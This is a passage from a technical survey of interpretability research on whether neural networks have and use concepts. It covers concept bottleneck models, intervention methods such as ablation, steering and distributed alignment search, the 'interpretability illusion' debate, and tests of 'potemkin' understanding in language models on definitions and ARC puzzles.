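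In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study these reasoning shortcuts in models trained without concept labels. For digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 shortcuts when engineers supply the rule for combining the digits, and about 100,000 when the network must also learn the rule. In one experiment, a network given the rule scored 0.99 out of 1 on the answers but only 0.43 on the digits. Similarly, a driving system could confuse pedestrians with red lights, because the car should stop for both.

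Some tasks rule out shortcuts. If the network must give the sum itself, the answer for two pictures of a 7 must be 14, so a network that can add and reads both pictures the same way must read each as 7. The same argument applies to every other digit. Bortolotti and colleagues report that this task has no shortcuts even when the network must learn to add. A bottleneck model without digit labels scored 0.98 on the sums and 0.99 on the digits.

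Their theorem gives a general condition under which any model that fits the training data perfectly has the intended concepts. The condition concerns pairs, each made up of a way of assigning readings to the true concepts and a rule for turning those readings into outputs. It is met when the only pairs that give the right output for every combination of concepts in the training data are the intended pair and versions that merely rename or reorder its concepts. The proof assumes that the input always reveals the true concepts, that these determine the output, and that spreading probability across several concepts cannot make the head more confident. Checking the condition for a realistic task is probably impractical because the number of possible assignments grows exponentially.

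Concept labels help, but they do not guarantee that the head uses the concepts correctly. In another experiment, the training data for the odd-or-even task never paired an even first digit with an odd second digit, so a network could fit the data by subtracting instead of adding. With labels for every digit, the model scored 0.40 on the missing combination, but it reached 0.97 when the experimenters also trained the head directly on the correct rule.

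A few labels may be enough to determine which concept a network assigns to each input. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to choose between assignments that fit the answers equally well.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

Labeling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs takes people a long time, so some engineers use other models to do it. Label-free bottleneck models use CLIP to measure how well an image matches a phrase such as "black wings". Another variant, VLG-CBM, uses Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions.

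Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared these labels with human ones in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* On images of birds, Grounding DINO had an average precision of 97 percent and found 90 percent of the labelled attributes, while CLIP's figures were 53 and 58 percent. On photographs of celebrities, Grounding DINO's figures fell to 56 and 54 percent, so a labelling model that works well on one dataset may be unreliable on another.

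Models with these problems often still gave good outputs. When predicting a celebrity's gender, the label-free model scored 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a model trained on human concept labels. But the label-free model's concepts scored only 0.41, compared with 0.75 for the other model's. The gap is large, though the absolute values are puzzling, because a concept score unrelated to its label should get about 0.5 on this measure. Debole and colleagues used fairly small labelling models, and larger ones would probably do better.

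### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Language models can also supply concepts for text. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers in which GPT-4 judges whether each concept applies, without human labels. For its own task of recognising hate speech, the paper uses simple adjectives as concepts because people can easily check them. Many such classifiers have a single concept layer near the output, but *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places bottlenecks in several layers.

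Generating text is harder, because the next word can depend on almost anything. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), bottlenecks often lose accuracy when they discard information that the concept list doesn't cover. One design adds an unlabelled pathway and trains it to contain no information about the named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead expands the list. Its model, Steerling, has more than 100,000 concepts, and its developers aim for millions.

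A model with a longer list of concepts needs less unnamed information, but its accuracy is also a poorer test of whether the concepts mean what they are named. Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage grows with the number of random concepts. Debole and colleagues likewise suspect that large vocabularies preserve information about the answer even when the concepts are meaningless. Good text from a model with 100,000 concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts' scores match their names.

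### What the construction guarantees

Poeta and colleagues describe models with built-in concepts as inherently transparent "at least to some extent", but the guarantee is fairly narrow. If there is no side pathway, the input affects the output only through the concept scores, and if the head is linear, anyone can calculate how much each score contributes to the output. However, the encoder is still an ordinary deep network, so the "black wings" score may respond to something else that often appears with black wings.

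The bird data make this especially likely. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that all training birds of one species have the same concept labels. The encoder could therefore recognise a crow first and infer its wing colour from the species, even though the model appears to infer the species from concepts such as wing colour.

There is also evidence that named concepts encourage better reasoning. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background during training, then changed the backgrounds for the test. The independent bottleneck model misidentified 48 percent of the birds, compared with 63 percent for the ordinary network. A concept such as black wings occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. But the bottleneck model's error was twice its error on the original photographs,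 so it probably still relied partly on the background.

The claim that concept bottleneck models are interpretable by construction is most convincing for independently trained models with rounded scores, because their heads learn only from true concept labels. Many later variants relax these restrictions to gain accuracy. Engineers can test a model for leakage by replacing all its concept scores with true labels. In a standard bottleneck model, a fall in accuracy is a clear sign of leakage, but Parisini and colleagues caution that a model can pass this test and still leak.

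## Testing by intervention whether a network uses a category

A layer can hold information that nothing downstream uses. Suppose a network adds three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and its last hidden layer computes the three values (*a* + *b*, *c*, *a*). If the output weights are 1, 1 and 0, the output is *a* + *b* + *c*. A linear probe can recover *a* exactly from the third value, but changing that value doesn't affect the output because its weight is zero. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use a simple network of this kind in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* to argue that probes cannot measure what a representation does. To find out whether a network uses a category, someone has to change the activation and observe the output. Correcting a score in a bottleneck model is one such intervention, but in an ordinary network no label shows where the concept is.

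### Removing and adding a direction

The simplest intervention, ablation, removes a direction. If v has length 1 and h is the activation, then

h′ = h − (v·h)v

has no component along v. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), the projection is 7 and the new activation is (0.8, −0.6). If a classifier stops recognising trucks when an engineer removes the "truck" direction, but not when the engineer removes a random one, it was probably using something along that direction. That something could still be a correlated concept, such as "road".

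If the intervention changes nothing, the conclusion is weaker, because the network may store the same information elsewhere. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite earlier work on language models' backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when an experimenter disables another part.

A network may use a feature even if removing it has inconsistent effects. Hoang and colleagues removed sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B and compared the rebuilt activation with and without each feature, so that reconstruction error would not count as an effect. They distinguish features tied to fixed information, such as facts about Paris, from features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing a copying feature should affect a different word in each prompt, and the effects they measured for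 such features were mostly scattered. Removing features tied to facts had more orderly effects, but these usually still spanned several output directions.

Steering adds a direction instead:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the steering. Steering is a more demanding test than removal because it has to produce a particular answer, whereas almost any disruption can damage performance. If adding the "truck" direction to the activation for an empty road makes the classifier answer "truck", the later layers can respond to that direction. But they may never respond to it on ordinary photographs, especially if α is large enough to produce activations that no photograph would. Hoang and colleagues also cite studies in which the effect of steering varied between prompts and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

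The choice of vector also matters, because steering with a probe's vector may change two concepts at once. In the earlier two-neuron example, the network represented "truck" along (1, 0) and "road" along (1, 1), and the best detector for trucks was (1, −1). Adding that detector to an activation adds two units of "truck" and subtracts one unit of "road".

### Swapping states between inputs

An interchange intervention does not require choosing α, because it uses a state that the network produced. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, records the state at one location, and copies it into the same location during a run on a base input. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

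Suppose a network sums three numbers, a, b and c, and an analyst thinks it computes a + b at some location and then adds c. The base is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source is (4, 5, 0). If the analyst is right, the state copied from the source holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the base's third number to it, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 counts against several other accounts of the location, but this source cannot tell those accounts apart from one another. A source of (4, 7, 1) can:

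| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 0) | Output with source (4, 7, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| b only | 9 | 11 |
| the final total | 9 | 12 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. A network that adds b and c first would give the same answers as this one in normal use, but it would fail the swap test at every location, because it never computes a + b.

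Causal abstraction generalises this test. The higher-level account is a small causal model, in this case S = a + b followed by output = S + c. An analyst matches each variable to its own part of the network, with no overlap, and gives a rule for translating the state of that part into a value of the variable. The network implements the account if setting a part to some state and translating the result always gives the same answer as setting the matching variable to the translated value. The separation of parts is important because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there may also be several valid ways to match the same network to the same account.

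Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. The account being tested was a tree that compares matching phrases and combines the results. A network based on the language model BERT was right 88 percent of the time and partly implemented the tree. A simpler network was right 46 percent of the time and showed no such structure. This suggests that the BERT-based network succeeded because it had learned something like the intended procedure, though two networks are too few to support a general conclusion.

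### Distributed alignment search

Swapping whole neurons fails when a variable is spread over several of them. Suppose a layer of two neurons writes a + b along (0.6, 0.8) and c along (−0.8, 0.6), and the output is the sum of the two projections. The base (1, 2, 3) gives the activation (−0.6, 4.2) and the source (4, 5, 0) gives (5.4, 7.2). Copying only the first neuron gives an output of 4.8, and copying only the second gives 10.2. Neither is 12. The experimenter should instead replace only the projection onto v = (0.6, 0.8):

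h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

The projections are 9 and 3, so the new activation is (−0.6, 4.2) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 9), and the output is 12.

In practice nobody knows v in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, a method for learning it. The method rotates the layer's activation space, swaps k of the new coordinates between base and source, and rotates back. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation so that the outputs after each swap match the account's predictions as closely as possible. The experimenter normally has to choose k by trial and error, according to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026). The measure of success is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the account's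 prediction.

Researchers also use the method to find where in a network a variable appears. *What's in a Name?* (2026) learned one direction in each layer of the language model OLMo-3-7B for the influence of affixes in drug names, and found the strongest effects around layers 7 to 10. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to". The right answer is Anna, the name that occurs only once. In their account, the model first computes whether the repeated name came first or second, then uses this to pick the other name.

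They looked for that position variable in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A single direction had an interchange accuracy of about 11 percent just before layer 8 and 69 percent just after it. Layer 8's attention block, which moves information between words, accounted for most of the rise, with 48 percent at its output. No single attention head (one of the parallel units inside the block) scored above 0 percent, so the variable seems to emerge from many heads together, and testing the heads one at a time would have missed it.

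### Pathways that are normally inactive

Makelov and colleagues argue that a learned direction can pass the swap test even though the network does not use it. They demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden neurons have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. The first neuron varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but always stays at 0. The third passes x to the output.

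With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along the third neuron, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected neuron's value differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the dormant neuron, which changes the output.

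This can happen in real networks. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, the feed-forward block computes 3,072 values and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues learned a direction for the position variable in this block at layer 8, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task. They measured the average percentage fall in the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A fall of 0 percent means no effect, and a fall of more than 100 percent means the wrong name now scores higher on average.

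| What the experimenters swapped | Fall in preference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole block slightly helped the model give the right name, but swapping one direction inside it cut the preference for that name almost in half. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, which is good evidence that the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues also think that dormant pathways explain why researchers can edit a fact in a language model by changing layers that do not seem to store it.

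Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Inputs make activations vary along some directions and later layers respond to others, and there is no reason to expect the two sets to match. A valid direction can therefore have a disconnected part. Their example is the third neuron of the copying network, (0, 0, 1). Without its disconnected part it becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The neuron then appears to fail the test, even though the network uses it to copy the input.

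The example is less damaging than it looks, because the swap formula needs a vector of length 1 and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. The swap gives 5 once that vector is rescaled, but it also gives 5 with the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer would make the suspect direction the one the network uses. They regard GPT-2 as different because a similar rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

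Wu and colleagues also argue that an interchange accuracy of 4.2 percent is a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 is right about 92 percent of the time. They warn that the fall in preference can mislead. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, the measured preference falls by about 50 percent although the model's answer has not changed. GPT-2's preference was much stronger, with average odds of about 33 to 1, so a fall of 46.7 percent would lower the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a task, and that three with an effect of this size could change the answer.

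A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is easier to criticise because they learned a direction from a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and would probably not work for any other fact. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

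The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Both found the position variable in the residual stream at layer 8, and both measured a score of about 4 percent in the feed-forward block. They disagree about whether a pathway that only an experimenter activates is part of the network's own computation. Such a pathway should not count if the question is whether a classifier uses "truck" on ordinary photographs, and the comparison with a swap of the whole component can help detect one.

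### Arbitrarily flexible alignment maps

Distributed alignment search only rotates the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on these maps, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
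- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has some activation that produces each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Intuitively, an unrestricted map can do the computation itself. In the summing network, each input has its own activation, so a map can recover the three input numbers from the activation. It can then compute b + c, even if the network never does, and the experimenter can swap that value. The map can convert the result back into an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The swap test then succeeds without providing any evidence about how the network adds.

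Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, the network receives four groups of four numbers, arranged in two pairs, and must answer yes if the groups match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 percent even in an untrained network with random weights.

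They repeated the name-completion task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on models with random weights. The maps also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task at all. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve their task.

But the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the number task, the maps never did much better than 50 percent for an algorithm that starts by copying the first group, probably because the maps were not flexible enough. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned maps failed. So testing on new kinds of input catches some of these false matches, but not all, since the maps for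 random networks had passed on new sentences with familiar names.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the maps to rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the interchange accuracy of rotations rose roughly as the model learned the task, while that of a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the intuition. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even rotations may learn part of the task.

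The restriction also assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. This supports using rotations for language models, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which would miss variables stored nonlinearly.

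This problem closely resembles the one with flexible probes, and similar controls should help. An experimenter can run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights, and can keep some names or objects out of the training data. If the random copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is evidence about the map, not the network.

### Completeness of a set of concepts

A network may use "stripes" and still base most of its decision on something else. The completeness score described earlier addresses this by measuring how much of the network's accuracy a whole set of concepts can recover. Yeh, Kim and colleagues calculate it in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* by inserting a small network, g, into the original one. They train g to turn the concept scores alone into an activation from which the original later layers can predict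 the label. In their experiments, g had one hidden layer of 500 units. They keep the later layers fixed so that the score depends on the network under study, and because training only g takes much less computation.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit among concepts by averaging how much each concept adds over every order in which the concepts could be included. Suppose "stripes" alone has a completeness of 0.5, "hooves" alone has 0.3, and the two together have 0.9. "Stripes" adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.55. "Hooves" adds 0.3 or 0.4, so its share is 0.35, and the shares sum to 0.9. The method also handles combinations that a TCAV score can miss. For example, if an output depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present, each concept receives a share of 0.5.

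A high completeness score shows that the concepts carry enough information, but not that the network uses them. If "snowy background" happens to identify every husky in the test set, g can turn the snow concept's score into a husky-like activation even if the network relies only on ears. A flexible g causes the same problem as a flexible alignment map. Yeh and colleagues also note that a set of concepts can be highly complete without making sense to people, in which case the network may rely on concepts that are hard to explain.

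Kůr and colleagues extend completeness to any method that turns activations into concepts and back, which includes sparse autoencoders. They define three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs. The reconstruction error R is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The fidelity error F is the difference between the network's normal output and its output from the rebuilt activation. The incompleteness M is the smallest output error that any function of the concepts could achieve. They prove that

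M ≤ F ≤ L·R

where L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the activation. If L = 2 and R = 0.1, the concepts can recover the output with an error of at most 0.2. The first inequality holds because running the rebuilt activation through the network is one possible function of the concepts, so the best function cannot do worse.

The bound gives a guarantee without a separate search for g, but L is probably large when many layers follow, which would make the guarantee weak. They also examine whether the contributions of individual concepts add up to the prediction. If the output is a linear function of the concepts plus a constant, three common ways of measuring contributions give the same results, and the contributions plus the constant sum exactly to the rebuilt prediction. One of the three is to set a concept to zero and record the change, so ablation and attribution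 agree in this case.

### Concept cloning in a deepfake detector

In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) combined several of these interventions to study a network that labels photographs of faces as real or fake. They learned 16 concepts, without labels, from the activations of the network's 12th block. Each concept has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it into the activation, which avoids the confusion between the two that can affect steering. They named the concepts afterwards based on the parts of the face that activated them, for example "fake mouth" and "real eyes".

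Some concepts were easy to detect but had almost no effect on the output. For example, "background" was active in every image, but the detector's answer was barely sensitive to it.

To clone concepts from one photograph to another, they write each activation as a neutral base plus a sum of concept directions:

X = X₀ + u1s1 + ... + u16s16

In the neutral base X₀, every concept detector is at its threshold. Each si is the direction that writes concept i, and ui is its strength. When the base from photograph A was combined with all 16 strengths from photograph B and run through the rest of the network, the output matched the detector's answer for B in 87.34 percent of cases.

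If the pairs were random, the baseline for comparison should be about 66 percent rather than 50. About 78 percent of the images are fake, so two random images are both real or both fake about 66 percent of the time, and doing nothing would already achieve that score. An improvement from 66 to 87 percent is still substantial. It shows that the 16 strengths together largely determine the decision, but the experiment changes all of them at once, so it does not test any single concept.

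In a second experiment, Vanian and colleagues added or removed selected concepts in photographs that the detector had misclassified, which corrected 99.8 percent of the errors. Because they chose the concepts that most strongly favour the right label, the result shows that these concept directions can control the output, as steering does, but not that the same concepts caused the original mistakes. In a smaller test on 20 photographs, they changed concepts one at a time. Removing "fake mouth" and "fake skin" and adding "real eyes" moved the detector's output for one fake photograph step by step towards "real".

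The names are also less certain than the effects. "Real nose" was active in 96.2 percent of real training faces and in at most 10 percent of the fakes made by three of the four forgery methods, but it was also active in 91.5 percent of the fakes made by the fourth, NeuralTextures. The detector is sensitive to this direction, so it probably uses the category, but the category also includes many noses in fake images. A more accurate name might be "nose without the traces of those three forgery methods".

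## Testing by questions whether a system has a category

Probes and interventions require access to a network's activations, which the developers of the strongest models generally keep private. Teachers similarly can't look inside a student's head, so they ask a few questions. If a student answers ten questions about haiku correctly, they conclude that the student knows what a haiku is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out what must be true for this inference to work on a language model.

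### Keystone sets

The framework starts with all strings of text relevant to a concept. For "haiku", these include poems and proposed definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). Only one interpretation, t, is correct. Checking directly whether someone's f equals t would mean asking about every string.

Teachers need far fewer questions because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of structured ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get haiku wrong in the same way every time. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people have. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that every f in F_h other than t differs from t on at least one of them.

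Suppose people misread "haiku" in only three ways: as 5-8-5, as any poem of three lines, or as any three lines with 17 syllables in total. No single poem exposes all three mistakes, but two poems do:

| Interpretation | 5-8-5 poem | 6-5-6 poem |
|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 (correct) | invalid | invalid |
| 5-8-5 | valid | invalid |
| any three lines | valid | valid |
| any three lines with 17 syllables | invalid | valid |
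| 5-7-5, or any three lines about cherry blossom | invalid | invalid |

The last row gives a misreading that no person has. A language model might acquire it if many of the haiku in its training data mention cherry blossom, and the model would pass as long as neither test poem mentions it. A system that calls every poem invalid would also pass. A teacher could add a question about a poem that mentions cherry blossom, but there are always other misreadings that fit a finite set of examples.

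Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only facades. A model has it if it answers a whole keystone set correctly but its interpretation is not t. They conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that language models can have, equals F_h, the set that humans can have. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that every misreading in F_l produces at least one wrong answer on the keystone set. But nobody has a list of those misreadings.

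### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by using definitions as keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts (12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases) and judged 94.2 percent of the definitions correct. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

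After the models defined a concept correctly, their failure rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers on that task to give guessing a failure rate of 1. The models were therefore wrong on about 27.5 percent of classifications, compared with 40 percent on each of the other two tasks.

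Some of these failures may have little to do with the concept. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but those tasks were demanding. One required a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can gain without another losing. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake on that task. Models got 31 to 41 percent of classifications of psychological biases wrong, but the correct answers were set by a majority vote of three psychologists on Reddit posts, some of which were probably unclear.

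The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the method and the objections to it still matter.

### Testing a model against itself

A model whose answers depend on how it is asked may have no single interpretation of a concept, unlike a person who consistently but wrongly thinks that haiku have 5-8-5 syllables. To measure this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked in a separate query whether each text was an example. Their incoherence score is twice the share of disagreements, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 is the level expected by chance. The average was 0.22, so the models' answers conflicted on 11 percent of texts. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.03. A high score is also a problem for the framework,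 which assumes that each model has some function f to compare with t.

A second automated test starts with questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answers one correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers in a separate query. It also inserts a subtle error into versions of its answers and grades those. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

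The grade differed from the expected one in 31 percent of cases, or 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because a disagreement means the answer or the grade is wrong, and the test misses cases where both are. It may be a lower bound on mistakes, but the mistakes need not concern the concept, because the grader had instructions to reject any answer with a flaw in its reasoning, and a model may also fail to insert a subtle error when asked. o3-mini scored 0.66 on this test despite nearly perfect coherence on the first, so the two tests probably measure different things.

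### Definitions as keystones

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, a correct definition doesn't show understanding even in people, and a model that defines a concept and then misapplies it is making a mistake people also make. The study it criticises had no human control group, only selected examples of errors that people who understand the concept supposedly wouldn't make. The post guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. That seems likely, but without measuring how often people fail, we can't tell how much of the gap between defining and applying a concept is peculiar to models.

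Mancoridis and colleagues tried larger keystone sets, which combined the definition with several classification questions. They counted a model as understanding the concept if it answered all ten further questions correctly, and found only modest gains. This standard is strict, because a system that understands the concept but gets 5 percent of questions wrong would answer all ten correctly only 60 percent of the time.

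Producing a definition also differs from recognising one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could detect terms used in the wrong context, but had trouble identifying incomplete definitions and sometimes rejected correct ones.

Models can also apply a concept more accurately than they can state it. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, invented concepts that no training text could define. Each input had seven or eight attributes, which could be low, medium or high, and a concept might be "attribute 2 is high and attribute 5 is low". They gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to rule out every other concept of the permitted kind. The models then labelled 67 to 83 percent of new inputs correctly, but the rules they stated gave the right label for only 50 to 63 percent, where 50 percent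 is chance. The stated rules included about seven attributes on average, although at most four mattered.

A wrong definition is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a category. However, accuracy of 67 to 83 percent doesn't show that the models had the intended category either, because a rough rule based on one or two attributes might be as accurate. Whether a model is better at defining a category or at applying it probably depends on the training text, which includes many definitions of "haiku" but none of a rule experimenters have just invented. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes models as having near-human command of form, and says their understanding in use is real but uneven and depends on the statistics of the training data.

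Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on this task. When they trained it only to state rules, it recovered 96 percent of them, but its accuracy on new inputs fell from 64 to 50 percent. When they trained it on both skills, it reached 97 percent on rules and 98 percent on new inputs. A network can apparently learn to define a concept without learning to apply it, but it can also learn both.

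### ConceptARC and unintended rules

Grid puzzles make it harder to rely on memorised definitions, because each puzzle has its own rule. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) warned that ARC might be too hard to be useful. ConceptARC contains 480 easier test puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept appears in many different forms, so a solver that has learned only one form should fail on the others.

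In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the rule as well as the final grid. When the grids were written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got up to 77.1 percent of the final grids right, compared with 73.0 percent for people who saw pictures. But the best models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did.

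Two puzzles provide real counterparts of the cherry-blossom haiku. In one, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule sorted the objects by size, then by the code number of their colour, and removed the first two. This worked on the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In the other puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 took the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-lowest code number, which happened to give the right answer. People who saw only the colours, not their code numbers, could not have used either rule.

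When the models saw pictures, the error was in the opposite direction. o3 got only 5.6 percent of grids right at its medium reasoning setting, or 29.2 percent when it could also run code. A test that scores only the final grid would miss that a substantial share of the models' rules still captured the intended concept.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts and gave each puzzle ten test grids. They tested only models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48 percent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.21 percent of puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17 percent.

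In most puzzles, the model may have had a rule that worked for some grids, or had the right rule but been unable to apply it reliably. The two simplest explanations do not fit these figures. If the model always had either the right rule or no useful rule, it would solve all ten grids in about 63 percent of puzzles and none in the rest. If it were equally likely to fail on every grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1 percent of puzzles.

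Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal representations of the puzzles. In one middle layer, puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, were closer together than puzzles that didn't in 73.4 percent of comparisons. For puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts, the figure was 64.5 percent. Chance is 50 percent in both cases. A human annotator recognised the intended concept in 96.75 percent of puzzles. So the model may solve "inside and outside" puzzles while mainly grouping them by something else. The experiment included no interventions to test whether the model uses these groupings.

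### Lapses and misunderstandings

People who know what a haiku is still sometimes miscount syllables. Repeating a question can help distinguish such lapses from misunderstandings. Someone who thinks a haiku's syllable pattern is 5-8-5 will give the same wrong answer each time, whereas someone who miscounts should make the mistake only some of the time.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the potemkin test to ARC puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After seeing the demonstrations, a model had to complete five tasks: write a program for the rule, classify pairs of grids, create a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The five models passed all five tasks on 21 to 58 percent of puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their scores for producing the output grid. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed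 all five on only 1 to 8 percent.

Part of this drop is expected from probability alone, since a model that passes each of five independent tasks 85 percent of the time will pass all five only 44 percent of the time. The models also began each task in a new conversation, so they had to work out the rule again. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 of the 400 older puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles in both. Much of the failure therefore varies from run to run, as lapses do.

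A further experiment used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks. Giving it each task once exposed at least one failure in 25.5 percent of trials, while giving it a single task five times did so in 20.2 percent, so repetition alone found most of the failures. But this selection excluded puzzles where the model reliably fails at one use of the rule, so the comparison probably understates how often the model can use a rule in one task but not in another.

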